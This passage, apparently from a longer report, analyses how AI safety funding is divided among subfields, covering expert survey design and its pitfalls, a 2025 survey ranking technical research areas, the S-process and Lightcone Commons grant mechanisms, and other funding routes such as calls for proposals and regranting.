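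As the total budget grows, the next dollar does less good in every subfield. If returns are logarithmic, a budget ten times larger, split in the same proportions, cuts every subfield's marginal return to a tenth. Returns are slightly better in Cook and Corlouer's model, where ten times the starting money about doubles the chance of success, from 32% to 67%. After such an increase, a grant that was clearly worth making at the old budget may do less good than a grant to another cause, or than the same grant made two years later.

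Waiting to spend makes sense only if capacity grows in the meantime. A subfield that can double in size every year without losing quality needs a little over three years to use ten times as much money. If nobody pays for the training and management that the first doubling requires, the subfield will be no more ready after three years than it is now.

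## Rating scales and expert surveys

Nobody has measured what another $10 million would do for alignment theory or advocacy, so the models in the last two sections depend on people's judgement. One way to collect it is to ask people who know the field to rate each subfield on two scales. A spend scale records how much they think the subfield now receives, either as a dollar estimate or as a band such as "$10 million to $100 million". A recommendation scale records what they think should happen to that amount, with ordered answers such as reduce, maintain or increase.

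Readers need both scales, because "increase" is vague advice without the current figure, and the current figure alone doesn't show whether spending should change.

### What the scales must specify

Survey designers need to specify whose spending a rating scale covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI companies spend $80 million a year on interpretability, foundations spend $20 million, and the best total would be $90 million. Total spending should then fall by 10%. But if the companies won't change their plans, foundations should make the whole cut by halving their grants. Two raters who agree on every figure could therefore give different answers, with one choosing "reduce slightly" for total spending and the other choosing "reduce by half" for foundation spending.

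Ratings also depend on the period over which grants are counted. A subfield that normally gets $10 million a year might win a three-year grant of $30 million. Its funding this year is $40 million if the whole grant is counted when awarded, or $20 million if the grant is spread evenly over three years. If the right amount is $30 million a year, a respondent using the first method would answer "reduce" and one using the second would answer "increase".

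A rater who ticks "maintain" could mean that a subfield should keep the same amount of money or the same share of total funding, and these differ when the total changes. A subfield that received $50 million in 2025 from the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* would need $163 million in 2026 to keep its 9% share of their growing total. At $50 million, its share would fall to 3%. Two raters who both tick "maintain" could therefore have in mind amounts that are $113 million apart.

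Raters also need to know how the money would otherwise be spent. If the form doesn't say, it will mix judgments about a subfield's funding relative to other subfields with judgments about its funding in absolute terms.

Broad bands on the spend scale lose a lot of information. If returns are logarithmic, a band from $10 million to $100 million leaves the marginal return uncertain by a factor of ten. A subfield could grow ninefold without leaving the band. The recommendation scale has a similar problem, because "increase" covers both a 5% rise and a 500% rise. Options such as "half as much", "the same", "twice as much" and "five times as much" would be more precise and take no longer to answer.

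The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, has tables that combine both kinds of judgement. One page lists interpretability at $175 million with medium returns and alignment theory at $50 million with high returns. But it gives the field's total spending as about $500 million in one place and about $100 million in another. The two subfields add up to $225 million, so the lower total and the subfield figures can't all be right. The page is therefore not usable as evidence on spending, but it is convenient for testing how such an error affects a recommendation.

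A rater's opinion that alignment theory deserves 15% of all AI safety money can imply either an increase or a cut, depending on the total. If theory now receives $50 million out of $500 million, 15% is $75 million, so its funding should rise by half. If the total is only $100 million, 15% is $15 million, so theory should lose 70% of its funding.

Suppose the lower total is correct and every subfield figure is five times too high. Interpretability then receives $35 million and theory $10 million. Their shares of the total haven't changed, so it may still be right to move money from subfields with medium returns to those with high returns. But a funder who had planned to move $30 million would leave interpretability with only $5 million.

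If only the figure for interpretability is five times too high, the error can also reverse a rater's judgment. A rater who thinks interpretability should get twice as much as theory, which gets $50 million, would call $175 million far too much and $35 million too little. The labels "medium" and "high" protect only partly against this error, because whoever assigned them may have started from the same spending figures. They also don't specify whether high returns are 20% better than medium ones or ten times better. Adding a row for "everything else" and checking that the rows sum to the total would have revealed the contradiction.

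### Too much, too little or about right

The best-known recommendation scale is in the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey conducted by NORC at the University of Chicago. Since 1973, interviewers have named national problems and asked whether the country is spending "too much money on it, too little money, or about the right amount". The list began with 11 areas, including space exploration, foreign aid and welfare, and had grown to 17 by 2006. Smith and Son (2019) could follow the answers over 45 years because NORC had kept asking the same question.

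Analysts often reduce the answers to one number by subtracting the percentage who say "too much" from the percentage who say "too little". This gives a simple ranking, but it hides how many people think spending is about right. A net score of 30 could mean that 35% want more and 5% want less, or that 65% want more and 35% want less. A funder should treat the first case as mostly settled and the second as disputed.

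Small changes in wording can affect answers more than the subject does. Since 1984 NORC has given a random part of its sample different names for the same 11 spending areas. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith 2006) pooled about 29,300 answers from 15 surveys. The last column shows the percentage who answered "too little" under the standard wording minus the percentage who did under the alternative.

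| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | +1.0 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

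The gap for welfare was at least 38 points in all 15 surveys. In a poll by AP-NORC (2020), a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, 62% of Americans said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, while 49% said it spent too much on welfare. Someone who saw only one of those results would be sure which way the public leaned, without knowing that the other wording reversed it.

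Some of these pairs differ in substance as well as tone. "Solving the problems of the big cities" names a result that almost everyone wants, whereas "assistance to big cities" names a payment. Drug rehabilitation is only one way of dealing with addiction. "Halting the rising crime rate" implies that crime is rising, which was often false. Smith found that this wording's advantage over "law enforcement" shrank after 1994 and suggests that more people may have noticed that crime was falling.

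AI safety has many similar pairs of labels. "Alignment theory" names an activity, while "making sure AI systems do what people intend" names a result. "Advocacy" could also be called "lobbying" or "helping legislators understand AI". Experts know what the labels refer to, so the effect on them is probably smaller than 40 points. But nobody has tested this, and a rater who dislikes lobbying may give it a lower score without considering its marginal return.

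Respondents can also ask for more of everything, because the question mentions no total and doesn't ask what they would cut. In AP-NORC's *Americans Are Dissatisfied with the Government’s Spending Priorities*, education, assistance to the poor and health top a long list of areas on which people thought the government spent too little in 2018. Foreign aid was an exception, and almost half thought it got too much. A government with a deficit can't act on these answers without raising taxes or borrowing more, and the answers don't show which option people would accept.

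Experts also tend to endorse most options when they don't have to choose among them. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society rated 50 statements about what companies developing advanced AI should do. On average, they agreed with every statement. Testing for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and several other measures each had 98% support. These ratings are good evidence that specialists support the measures, but they would be little help to a company deciding which ten to fund.

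### Answers that move with spending

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. A thermostat calls for heat when the room is colder than its setting and stops when the room warms up, although the setting hasn't changed. In the same way, people compare what the government spends with what they would like it to spend:

$R = P^* - P$

Here $P^*$ is the amount people want, $P$ is the amount the government spends, and $R$ is how strongly they call for more. If people want a programme to get $100 million and it gets $60 million, they answer "too little". If its funding then rises to $120 million, they answer "too much", although they still want $100 million.

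Answers about whether spending is too low can change because people want a different amount spent or because they think the amount being spent has changed. Between 2008 and 2010, the net percentage of Americans who thought the country spent too little on the environment fell from 58.7% to 48.5%. They may have cared less about the environment during a recession, or they may have noticed that federal spending had jumped in 2009. We can't separate the two explanations using the percentages alone.

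By contrast, the share of AI researchers who thought society should give AI safety research "more" or "much more" priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*. Spending on the field was also growing fast over those years, so if the researchers knew this, the amount they wanted must have grown even faster. But many of them work outside the field and probably didn't know how much it received, in which case they were only judging how important the research is.

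Any verdict on a subfield needs a date because funding can change quickly. "Too little" may have been correct in early 2025 but wrong a year later, after Coefficient Giving's technical grants more than tripled.

### The 2025 survey of technical priorities

*Expert Survey* comes from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and elsewhere, who describe it as the first to rank a comprehensive set of technical research areas. They listed 105 areas in 20 categories, from "debate", in which AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, to the physical security of data centres. The survey did not cover governance.

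The researchers invited 515 people, most of whom had written important papers on the listed areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at nonprofits. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% specialized in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them. They produced 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area.

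Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The promise score is the product of the two average ratings, so its maximum is 25.

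The researchers ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. The table shows some of them, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
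| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 6 | Finding abilities that tests have missed | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 44 | Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 59 | Theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
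| 60 | Mapping the features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Six of the top ten areas were ways of testing for dangerous abilities, and every area on interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 30. The general theory of why neural networks learn ranked near the bottom.

Interpretability research ranked both high and low in the survey. Checking and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, and raters largely agreed about it. Mapping features and circuits ranked 60th, with some of the sharpest disagreement in the survey. A single item for interpretability would have averaged these into a middling score that didn't help a funder decide which projects to back.

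Security work shows why the $10 million in the question matters. Respondents rated access control among the most important areas but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. The researchers infer that this and several other security areas need larger, multi-year programmes. Access control's low rank is therefore a reason for a small donor to look elsewhere, but a foundation with $1 billion to spend would first need to know what $100 million could achieve.

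### How far to trust the ranking

The exact order near the top means very little, because four of the top five areas got their importance scores from three or four people. If one of the three who gave the leading area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, the area would have finished sixth, with a promise score of 18.4. Pluralistic value alignment, which tries to make AI serve people with different values, came 19th but would have come second if two of its four raters had answered one step higher on both questions.

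The survey gives better evidence about areas with more raters. Sixteen people assessed the search for abilities that tests missed, and they agreed with each other more than the raters of any other area did. Eleven assessed the theory of embedded agents and were close to neutral on whether $10 million would help. A funder can put more weight on these results than on the top ranking.

Respondents chose which areas to rate, so different groups scored different areas, and a strict group could give the same kind of work a much lower score than a generous one. Experts may also favour their own specialities, which the researchers couldn't check because the answers were anonymous. The mathematics of training received some of the lowest scores even though its raters had picked it as a category they knew, which is mild evidence against this bias.

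The promise scores also rank the areas without measuring how far apart they are. The top area scores 4.6 times as much as the bottom one. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the first eleven areas would have kept their order, but the top score would have been almost ten times the bottom one. Nothing in the answers favours either numbering, so a funder who divided money in proportion to the scores would be relying on an arbitrary choice.

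Cut-offs can also be misapplied. The researchers say their list of the 15 most promising areas includes only those that average at least 4 on both questions, yet two of the 15 average below 4 on tractability. Applying the rule strictly would replace them with two others, one of which is pluralistic value alignment. A small slip like this could keep a research area off a funder's reading list.

Twenty-nine areas dropped out because too few people rated them. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Their absence reflects who answered the survey more than how valuable the areas are. Respondents also proposed 16 research directions that were not on the list.

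*Expert Survey* calls tests for dangerous abilities "undercapitalized", but its questions didn't cover how much money the areas were getting. Of the 31 respondents who gave this kind of work priority, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people. Evaluations may already have been getting most of Open Philanthropy's technical grants. The work could still deserve more money, since the tractability question was about an additional $10 million, but respondents who didn't know the current total couldn't take it into account.

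### A poll of the field's leaders

A February 2026 poll at an invitation-only summit on existential risk produced a very different list. Fifty-nine attendees rated whether, on the current margin, the community working on these risks should direct more or fewer resources to each one, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

Among the dangers, the field's leaders most wanted to fund work to stop people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. This work averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 leaders wanted more of it. Ways to prevent AI from concentrating power were among the areas that too few of the technical specialists in the 2025 survey had rated.

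The average rating for work against a takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, but respondents were split by when they expected AGI. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this work, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. Reporting only the average would have wrongly suggested that respondents were mildly satisfied with current funding.

Respondents could also choose up to three of 14 subfields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were among the most chosen, while only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. The limit of three made respondents choose between subfields, which the 1-to-5 ratings had not. But respondents didn't say how much more each subfield needed. Someone who thought technical research should grow by 50% and advocacy should triple might have left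 technical research off their list, so the other 85% didn't necessarily think it had enough.

The word "resources" was also ambiguous. Many people at the summit thought a lack of talent, rather than money, was holding the field back, so "more resources for advocacy" could mean better people, whom a larger grant might not supply.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared many views and had drawn their attention to essays about AI-enabled takeovers. The organisers accepted that this might have had some effect, but thought many people had probably answered before reading much of the material. Comparing early answers with late ones would be an easy way to check, but it wouldn't fix the larger problem of selection. When another survey asked AI researchers in general what worried them most about AI, only 3% put existential risks first.

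### Better ways to ask

The simplest way to force a trade-off is to give each rater a fixed sum to divide. If everyone has $100 million to share among the subfields, nobody can ask for more of everything, and the average answers add up to $100 million. Subtracting a subfield's current funding from its average answer gives the recommended change. If raters on average give governance research $30 million and it now gets $10 million of a $100 million budget, they recommend another $20 million for it.

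The weakness of this method is that the list of budget lines affects the answer. Suppose the form has three lines for different kinds of interpretability and one for governance. A rater who starts from an equal split has given interpretability 75% before thinking about it. Showing raters the subfields first, then the lines within each, would reduce the problem. Raters may also find it hard to design a whole budget when they know only two or three parts of it well.

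Asking about the next $10 million is easier and closer to what most funders have to decide. The tractability question in the 2025 survey is similar, but raters give their agreement with a statement about "significant" progress, so an area that just meets that threshold can get the same rating as one that would make five times as much progress. It would be better to tell raters that a subfield will get $40 million next year from everyone except AI companies, then ask how much good another $10 million would do there, relative to a score of 100 for the same sum spent on evaluations.

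Comparisons like these give numbers that a funder can use as ratios, but a few extreme answers can dominate the average. If nine raters say 50 for alignment theory and one says 1,000, the average of 145 makes theory look better than evaluations, while the median of 50 makes it look half as good. The funder should decide how to combine the answers before seeing them. Asking about a second and third $10 million would show how quickly raters expect returns to fall. Some funders already use curves of expected returns to allocate money.

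Asking experts for ranges helps separate firm verdicts from weak ones. If an expert thinks advocacy should get between $15 million and $60 million and it now gets $5 million, spending is too low by any figure in that range. But if the same expert's range for interpretability is $20 million to $80 million and it gets $40 million, the expert can't tell whether spending is too high or too low, though a three-way scale would probably have recorded "about right".

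Surveys need to publish how far raters disagree with each other, even when they use careful ranges. In the 2025 survey, raters disagreed most about designing AI systems whose safety people can verify. The spread was so wide that some of the area's 12 raters must have rated it very highly and others very poorly, although its average scores of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability suggest lukewarm support. A funder who wants to back several independent approaches may prefer an area like this to one that everyone considers fairly good.

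Recording each rater's own subfield would let readers compare insiders with outsiders. If interpretability researchers value the next $10 million for interpretability at 150 and everyone else values it at 60, the gap could come from bias or from knowledge. The ratings wouldn't show which, but they would show that the verdict depends on which group you believe. *Expert Survey* recommends recording raters' subfields next time. This will be of little use if an area still has only three raters, because excluding insiders could leave nobody.

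Repeating the survey with the same wording would test whether raters pay attention to spending. Suppose funding for an area triples and just as many people say it needs more. They may see a greater need, or they may never have known how much the area receives. Printing current spending on the form would rule out the second explanation. It would also be worth giving part of the sample a different wording, as the General Social Survey does, though this needs more than 53 people.

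Getting enough people to answer is the hardest part, since nine in ten of those invited in 2025 didn't take part. Paying them might help, and so would a shorter list. If 53 people each rated the same ten subfields, they would make 530 assessments, slightly fewer than in 2025, but every subfield would have 53 ratings instead of about five. The shorter list would hide differences within subfields, such as the one between two parts of interpretability that ranked 13th and 60th, so a second round would have to assess the parts of each subfield where the first found a large gap.

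## How funders turn judgements into grants

Surveys record what experts would like, but a subfield gets money only when a funder approves a grant to a particular person or organisation. Funders mostly judge applicants one at a time, and a subfield's total is the sum of the grants they approve. Few decide at the start of the year that, say, governance research should get 30% of their budget.

A funder's spending can be lopsided across subfields even if every grant decision is sensible. Suppose a funder receives 40 applications from interpretability researchers and 4 from advocates, all of similar size and quality, and approves half of each. Interpretability gets ten times as much money, although the funder never compared the two subfields. The split depends heavily on who hears about a programme, who reads the applications and how the readers settle their disagreements.

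### The S-process

The S-process, short for "simulation process", is the procedure closest to the economists' rule of equal marginal returns. Evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar given to each applicant, and an algorithm allocates the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used it for years to distribute Jaan Tallinn's money.

Under the rules in *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, every application to the round is also a request for a "speculation grant", an early payment from one of a group of people with their own budgets. An applicant who gets one is guaranteed a place in the round. Evaluators can add other applicants, but over 95% of the applications they assessed in past rounds had a speculation grant. Most applicants therefore have to persuade one of these people before the evaluators consider them.

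Tallinn chooses the evaluators. In 2021 he looked for people with varied views and made part of the selection random. Evaluators declare their conflicts of interest and can't fund an applicant they are too close to, though other evaluators can.

Each evaluator then draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In 2021, evaluators set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how much the curve bent between those points. The evaluators investigate applicants, argue about them in several meetings and revise their curves until a deadline.

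The algorithm spends the money in small turns, each worth $1,000 in 2021. On each turn, money from one evaluator's budget goes to the applicant that evaluator now rates highest, given what applicants have already received. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the design generally favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that every evaluator is excited about.

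The funder also draws curves showing the value of trusting each evaluator with more money, and uses them to decide how much each evaluator controls. In 2021 the evaluator with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least. The funder can change the final amounts.

### A small round by hand

Suppose two evaluators, Maya and Leo, each have $300,000 to grant. Three organisations have applied: a group that runs evaluations, an interpretability lab and an alignment theory group. The table shows how much each evaluator values the first dollar given to each applicant.

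| Evaluator | Evaluations | Interpretability | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Leo | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Every value falls by 2 for each $100,000 the applicant receives from either evaluator, until it reaches zero. Each turn is worth $100,000 to keep the arithmetic simple, and Maya goes first.

| Turn | Evaluator | Evaluations | Interpretability | Theory | $100,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
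| 1 | Maya | 10 | 9 | 0 | Evaluations |
| 2 | Leo | 6 | 0 | 7 | Theory |
| 3 | Maya | 8 | 9 | 0 | Interpretability |
| 4 | Leo | 6 | 0 | 5 | Evaluations |
| 5 | Maya | 6 | 7 | 0 | Interpretability |
| 6 | Leo | 4 | 0 | 5 | Theory |

Each applicant ends up with $200,000. Maya pays for all the interpretability work, Leo pays for all the theory, and they share the cost of the evaluations. The result is the same if Leo goes first. If they gave $1,000 per turn, the evaluations group would get about $233,000 and the other two about $183,000 each.

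Theory gets a third of the money even though Maya thinks it is worthless. If the two evaluators averaged their curves and spent the $600,000 together, evaluations would get $300,000, interpretability $200,000 and theory $100,000. Compared with averaging, taking turns gives more to a subfield with one strong supporter and less to one that every evaluator moderately favours.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund combined the two methods. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes an artificial evaluator whose curves were the average of the twelve real evaluators' curves. The artificial evaluator directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from it. MIRI got nothing from it, but a panel of three people supplied $1.56 million of MIRI's $1.61 million.

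Changing the budgets doesn't always change the grants. Suppose Maya gets $400,000 and Leo gets $200,000, and Maya takes two turns for each of Leo's. All three applicants still receive $200,000, because Maya now pays for all the evaluations and Leo can spend everything on theory. But a subfield with only one supporter can't get more than that person's budget. If Leo has only $100,000, theory gets at most $100,000, because nobody else will pay for it.

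### Misleading answers

Maya can get more of what she wants by misreporting her views. If she claims that the first dollar for evaluations is worth 4 instead of 10, her whole budget goes to interpretability and Leo pays for evaluations. Evaluations still get $200,000, but interpretability, which only Maya values, rises to $300,000, and theory, which only Leo values, falls to $100,000.

If Leo also claims that evaluations is worth 4, each of them leaves it for the other to fund. Evaluations then gets $100,000, half of what it would get if both answered honestly, although it is the only applicant they both value.

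Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been an evaluator in four of the fund's rounds, thinks this problem is manageable. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says people can game the process to some extent, but not without making it obvious. A funder can then cut a cheat's budget or choose someone else next time. This works well among a dozen people who talk for hours and hope to be invited back, but may work less well among strangers.

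Applicants have reason to exaggerate how much money they could use. In 2021, evaluators' curves by default showed the value of each extra dollar falling in a straight line, reaching zero at the last useful dollar. Suppose two groups each need $200,000, and the round's money runs out when the next dollar is worth half as much as either group's first. If one group says it could use no more than $200,000, it gets $100,000. If the other persuades evaluators that it could use $400,000, it gets the full $200,000 it needs. Evaluators could bend the curves to correct for this, but they didn't correct for it fully. A laboratory with large computing bills can exaggerate its needs this way more easily than a theorist who needs one salary.

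The 2021 curves could also only slope downwards, so they could not represent a laboratory that needs $500,000 to open and could do nothing useful with $100,000. This made them better suited to established subfields than to new ones.

The evaluators also understated how much they thought grants differed in value. Someone who thinks one grant would do a hundred times as much good as another should enter a number a hundred times as large. In 2021 nobody entered numbers that far apart, and the evaluators mostly used the numbers to rank applicants. Understating the differences spreads money across more applicants than the evaluators' beliefs would justify.

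Honest estimates of marginal value can create bad incentives too. Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) warns against asking only what one more dollar would do, because organisations then gain by leaving their best work unfunded. For example, an evaluations group that pays for its most important tests first and then applies for help with a newsletter will look like a worse investment than a rival that paid for the newsletter first and now says its tests are at risk.

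### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

In the fund's 2026 round, more than 200 applications remained after the first filter, and the fund expected each evaluator to work for about 30 hours. That is less than nine minutes per application, even without subtracting time for meetings. Mowshowitz has consistently worked longer, sometimes several times as long, but still found the time too short and says the process "was clearly breaking down".

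Evaluators with little time rely on what they already know. In 2021 only some applicants got an investigation, usually by one person over not many hours, and some still received six- or seven-figure grants. Applicants whom an evaluator already knew and trusted had a large advantage, as did projects with a familiar story about how they would help, such as a series of policy papers. Unfamiliar theory is at a disadvantage because an evaluator may need a day to find out whether it makes sense.

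Evaluators who are short of time also leave whole subfields to each other. In 2025 Mowshowitz gave low priority to training and other work that supports the field indirectly, because he expected his colleagues to cover it. The training programme MATS got $289,000 from the main panel and nothing from his panel. His panel did give $200,000 to another training programme, AI Safety Camp, so at least one of its members supported training. But if every evaluator had expected the others to cover training, it would have received nothing, even though no one had judged it a poor use of money.

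### What Lightcone Commons changed

Oliver Habryka, who had helped build the fund's software, opened the S-process to other donors in July 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform for anyone reasonably likely to give at least $50,000 in a round. A similar earlier programme, described in *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, offered to show donors the applications and let them bring their own evaluators.

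On the new platform, every participant enters a "funding order". For example, a participant might fund project A until the next dollar would do as much good at project B, then fund both until a third project becomes equally attractive. Donors can include evaluators as well as projects in their order. When several participants want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

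For example, suppose a donor with $1 million wants a project to have $100,000, and a donor with $3 million wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000, so the smaller donor pays $25,000 and the larger one $75,000. The larger donor then pays the other $50,000 alone. Either could still save money by pretending not to care about the project, but by default every donor and evaluator can see everyone's funding order.

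Habryka also reduced the demands on evaluators, who no longer have to look at every application or attend meetings. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms. Evaluators can specialise, and Mowshowitz plans to leave out most projects outside his main interests. This should improve the assessments within each subfield, but applicants in subfields that no evaluator covers might get no serious assessment, even though a screening team reads and labels every application. The older process was at least meant to assign each application to an evaluator.

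Applicants should get answers sooner from Lightcone Commons than from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose rounds take six to eight months. Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months and aims to announce recommendations two months after each deadline.

Another change removes an advantage for applicants with several donors. In 2025 the fund's algorithm boosted organisations that agreed to take some of their money as a pledge to match other donations, which probably helped established organisations more than newcomers. Lightcone Commons instead lets evaluators decide whether such a pledge makes a grant better value.

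Evaluators earn 2% of the money donated on their recommendation, or $100,000 on $5 million. The fee pays for more careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for recommending what donors already like. Habryka suggests that donors spend about 10 hours choosing evaluators to trust, or about 50 hours if they choose projects themselves. Most busy donors will presumably choose evaluators. The split among subfields will then depend less on what donors think of interpretability or governance than on which evaluators they trust.

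### Calls for proposals

A call for proposals is closer to a plan, because the funder chooses the topics before anyone applies. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical research this way, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Coefficient Giving also ran a call for governance work, which closed in January 2026.

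The main advantage of a public call on a single subject is that applicants in a neglected field don't have to compete with those in popular ones. An alignment researcher who applies to the Alignment Project competes with other alignment researchers, but in an S-process round they might lose to a think tank or a biosecurity group. A public call also reaches people who don't know any grantmakers, such as university mathematicians.

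Calls for proposals work best for research that divides into projects with a clear question, a budget and an end date. They suit university researchers, who write proposals regularly. They work poorly for advocacy, because a bill may come up for a vote before applications close, and for organisations that need general support for ten years.

They also miss anything the organisers didn't think of. Even the long list in the 2025 expert survey had such gaps. A funder can add an open category to a call, but applicants in that category face the same competition as before.

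Naming a subject for a grant round doesn't guarantee that the money will go to it. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a "Freedom Track" for work on AI and individual liberty and a "Fairness Track" for work on sharing AI's benefits and power more equally. It expected the evaluators on each track to direct $2 million to $4 million but allowed them to fund any application. Freedom Track evaluators directed $13.99 million, including the $1.56 million for MIRI. Applications that targeted freedom alone received $1.11 million. For its 2026 rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, the fund chose separate evaluators who consider only applications to their own round.

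### Grants chosen by staff

At Coefficient Giving, professional grantmakers choose most grants, and they often approach organisations before anyone applies. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will recruit mathematicians.

Staff can also make grants that a panel of part-time evaluators would struggle to assess. The $160 million for Resolution was nearly five times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. A full-time grantmaker can follow one subfield for years, notice that an organisation is missing and help someone start it.

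A subfield's funding depends on whether the foundation has an employee who understands it. Coefficient organises most of its AI teams by theme and says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. If the only grantmaker who understands a subject leaves, good projects may wait months for a replacement, even when the foundation has plenty of money.

Limited staff time also favours large grants, since a funder may need as long to investigate a theorist's request for $80,000 as a laboratory's request for $2 million. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger budgets, often for computing or higher salaries. This helps experimental research more than work that needs only a few people and little equipment.

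### Regranting

Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget from which they make grants on their own judgement. At Manifund, these grants are public and the money can arrive within days, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The "speculators" at the Survival and Flourishing Fund have a similar role, but their approval also gives applicants access to the main round.

Regranting is good at finding small and early projects, such as a student's first experiment or a year of theory by someone without a university post. The regrantor may know the person's work long before there is anything to put in an application. Mowshowitz thinks donors do best where they have this kind of local knowledge. Large funders have probably already backed the best opportunities that are easy to recognise, and others have turned down many of those still looking for money.

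The same reliance on personal knowledge excludes people whom no regrantor has met. It can also exclude a subfield because of one person's theory of what matters. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* sets out the views of a grantmaker whom a private donor supports through Lightcone Commons. The grantmaker is wary of theory without a clear route to aligning superintelligence, and of training programmes that mostly supply staff to AI companies. These opinions are reasonable, but a donor who hands over a budget adopts them as funding policy. Using several regrantors who disagree reduces the risk of such exclusions.

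Lightcone Commons has a version of regranting that reimburses grantors when their projects later win funding. If a "direct grantor" gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the grantor's budget gets the $10,000 back. Grantors can therefore help at once without losing money on projects that others will support later. But this gives them a weak incentive to copy the evaluators' taste, because backing projects the evaluators will like costs them least. To counter this, Habryka encourages donors to refund part of the grants that narrowly missed the cut.

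### Calls for founders

All these procedures work poorly when a subfield has no organisations to fund. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a call for people to start new ones. Its *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and says some basic problems in AI safety have no owner. The foundation is looking for founders through talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals.

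A call for founders suits work that needs a permanent institution, such as auditing or incident investigation. It is less useful to a lone theorist or an existing group that wants two more researchers. It also favours people with the confidence and savings to leave a job. Coefficient thinks many potential founders now work at leading AI companies. These people know the technology well, but after leaving they may still see problems as their former employers do, and some will still own shares in those companies.

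Grants to start new organisations take longer to produce results than ordinary grants. A founder has to hire people, find an office and win the trust of companies or governments before the organisation can do much. If many of the new organisations do well, they will need far more money in a few years, so the initial grants partly commit the funder's future budget.

### One dominant funder

Coefficient Giving supplies a large share of the field's money, so its judgements have unusual influence. Suppose all funders together spend $100 million a year and one foundation supplies $70 million of it. If advocacy should get $10 million and the foundation won't fund it, the others would have to spend a third of their $30 million on it. They probably won't, so an area the largest funder wrongly overlooks ends up underfunded across the whole field.

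Applicants are also likely to adapt. A researcher who could work on either of two problems has good reason to choose the one the main funder likes, and to hesitate before criticising that funder in public. After a few years, the applications will seem to confirm the funder's priorities, because few people will still be proposing anything else.

There are fewer independent sources of money than there are grant programmes. Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and was the largest funder of Lightspeed Grants in 2023. He and Dustin Moskovitz, who already gives through Coefficient, were due to be among the largest funders of the first Lightcone Commons round. An applicant rejected by Coefficient may still do better at Lightcone Commons, because different people will read the application.

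Independent judgement matters more than the number of donors. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna says that she and Moskovitz always intended Coefficient's research and recommendations to be shared infrastructure for other donors. If 50 new donors follow Coefficient's advice, the field will have more money and better protection against any one donor losing interest, but it won't have 50 independent opinions about interpretability. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, but most of that money depends on a tiny number of advisers.

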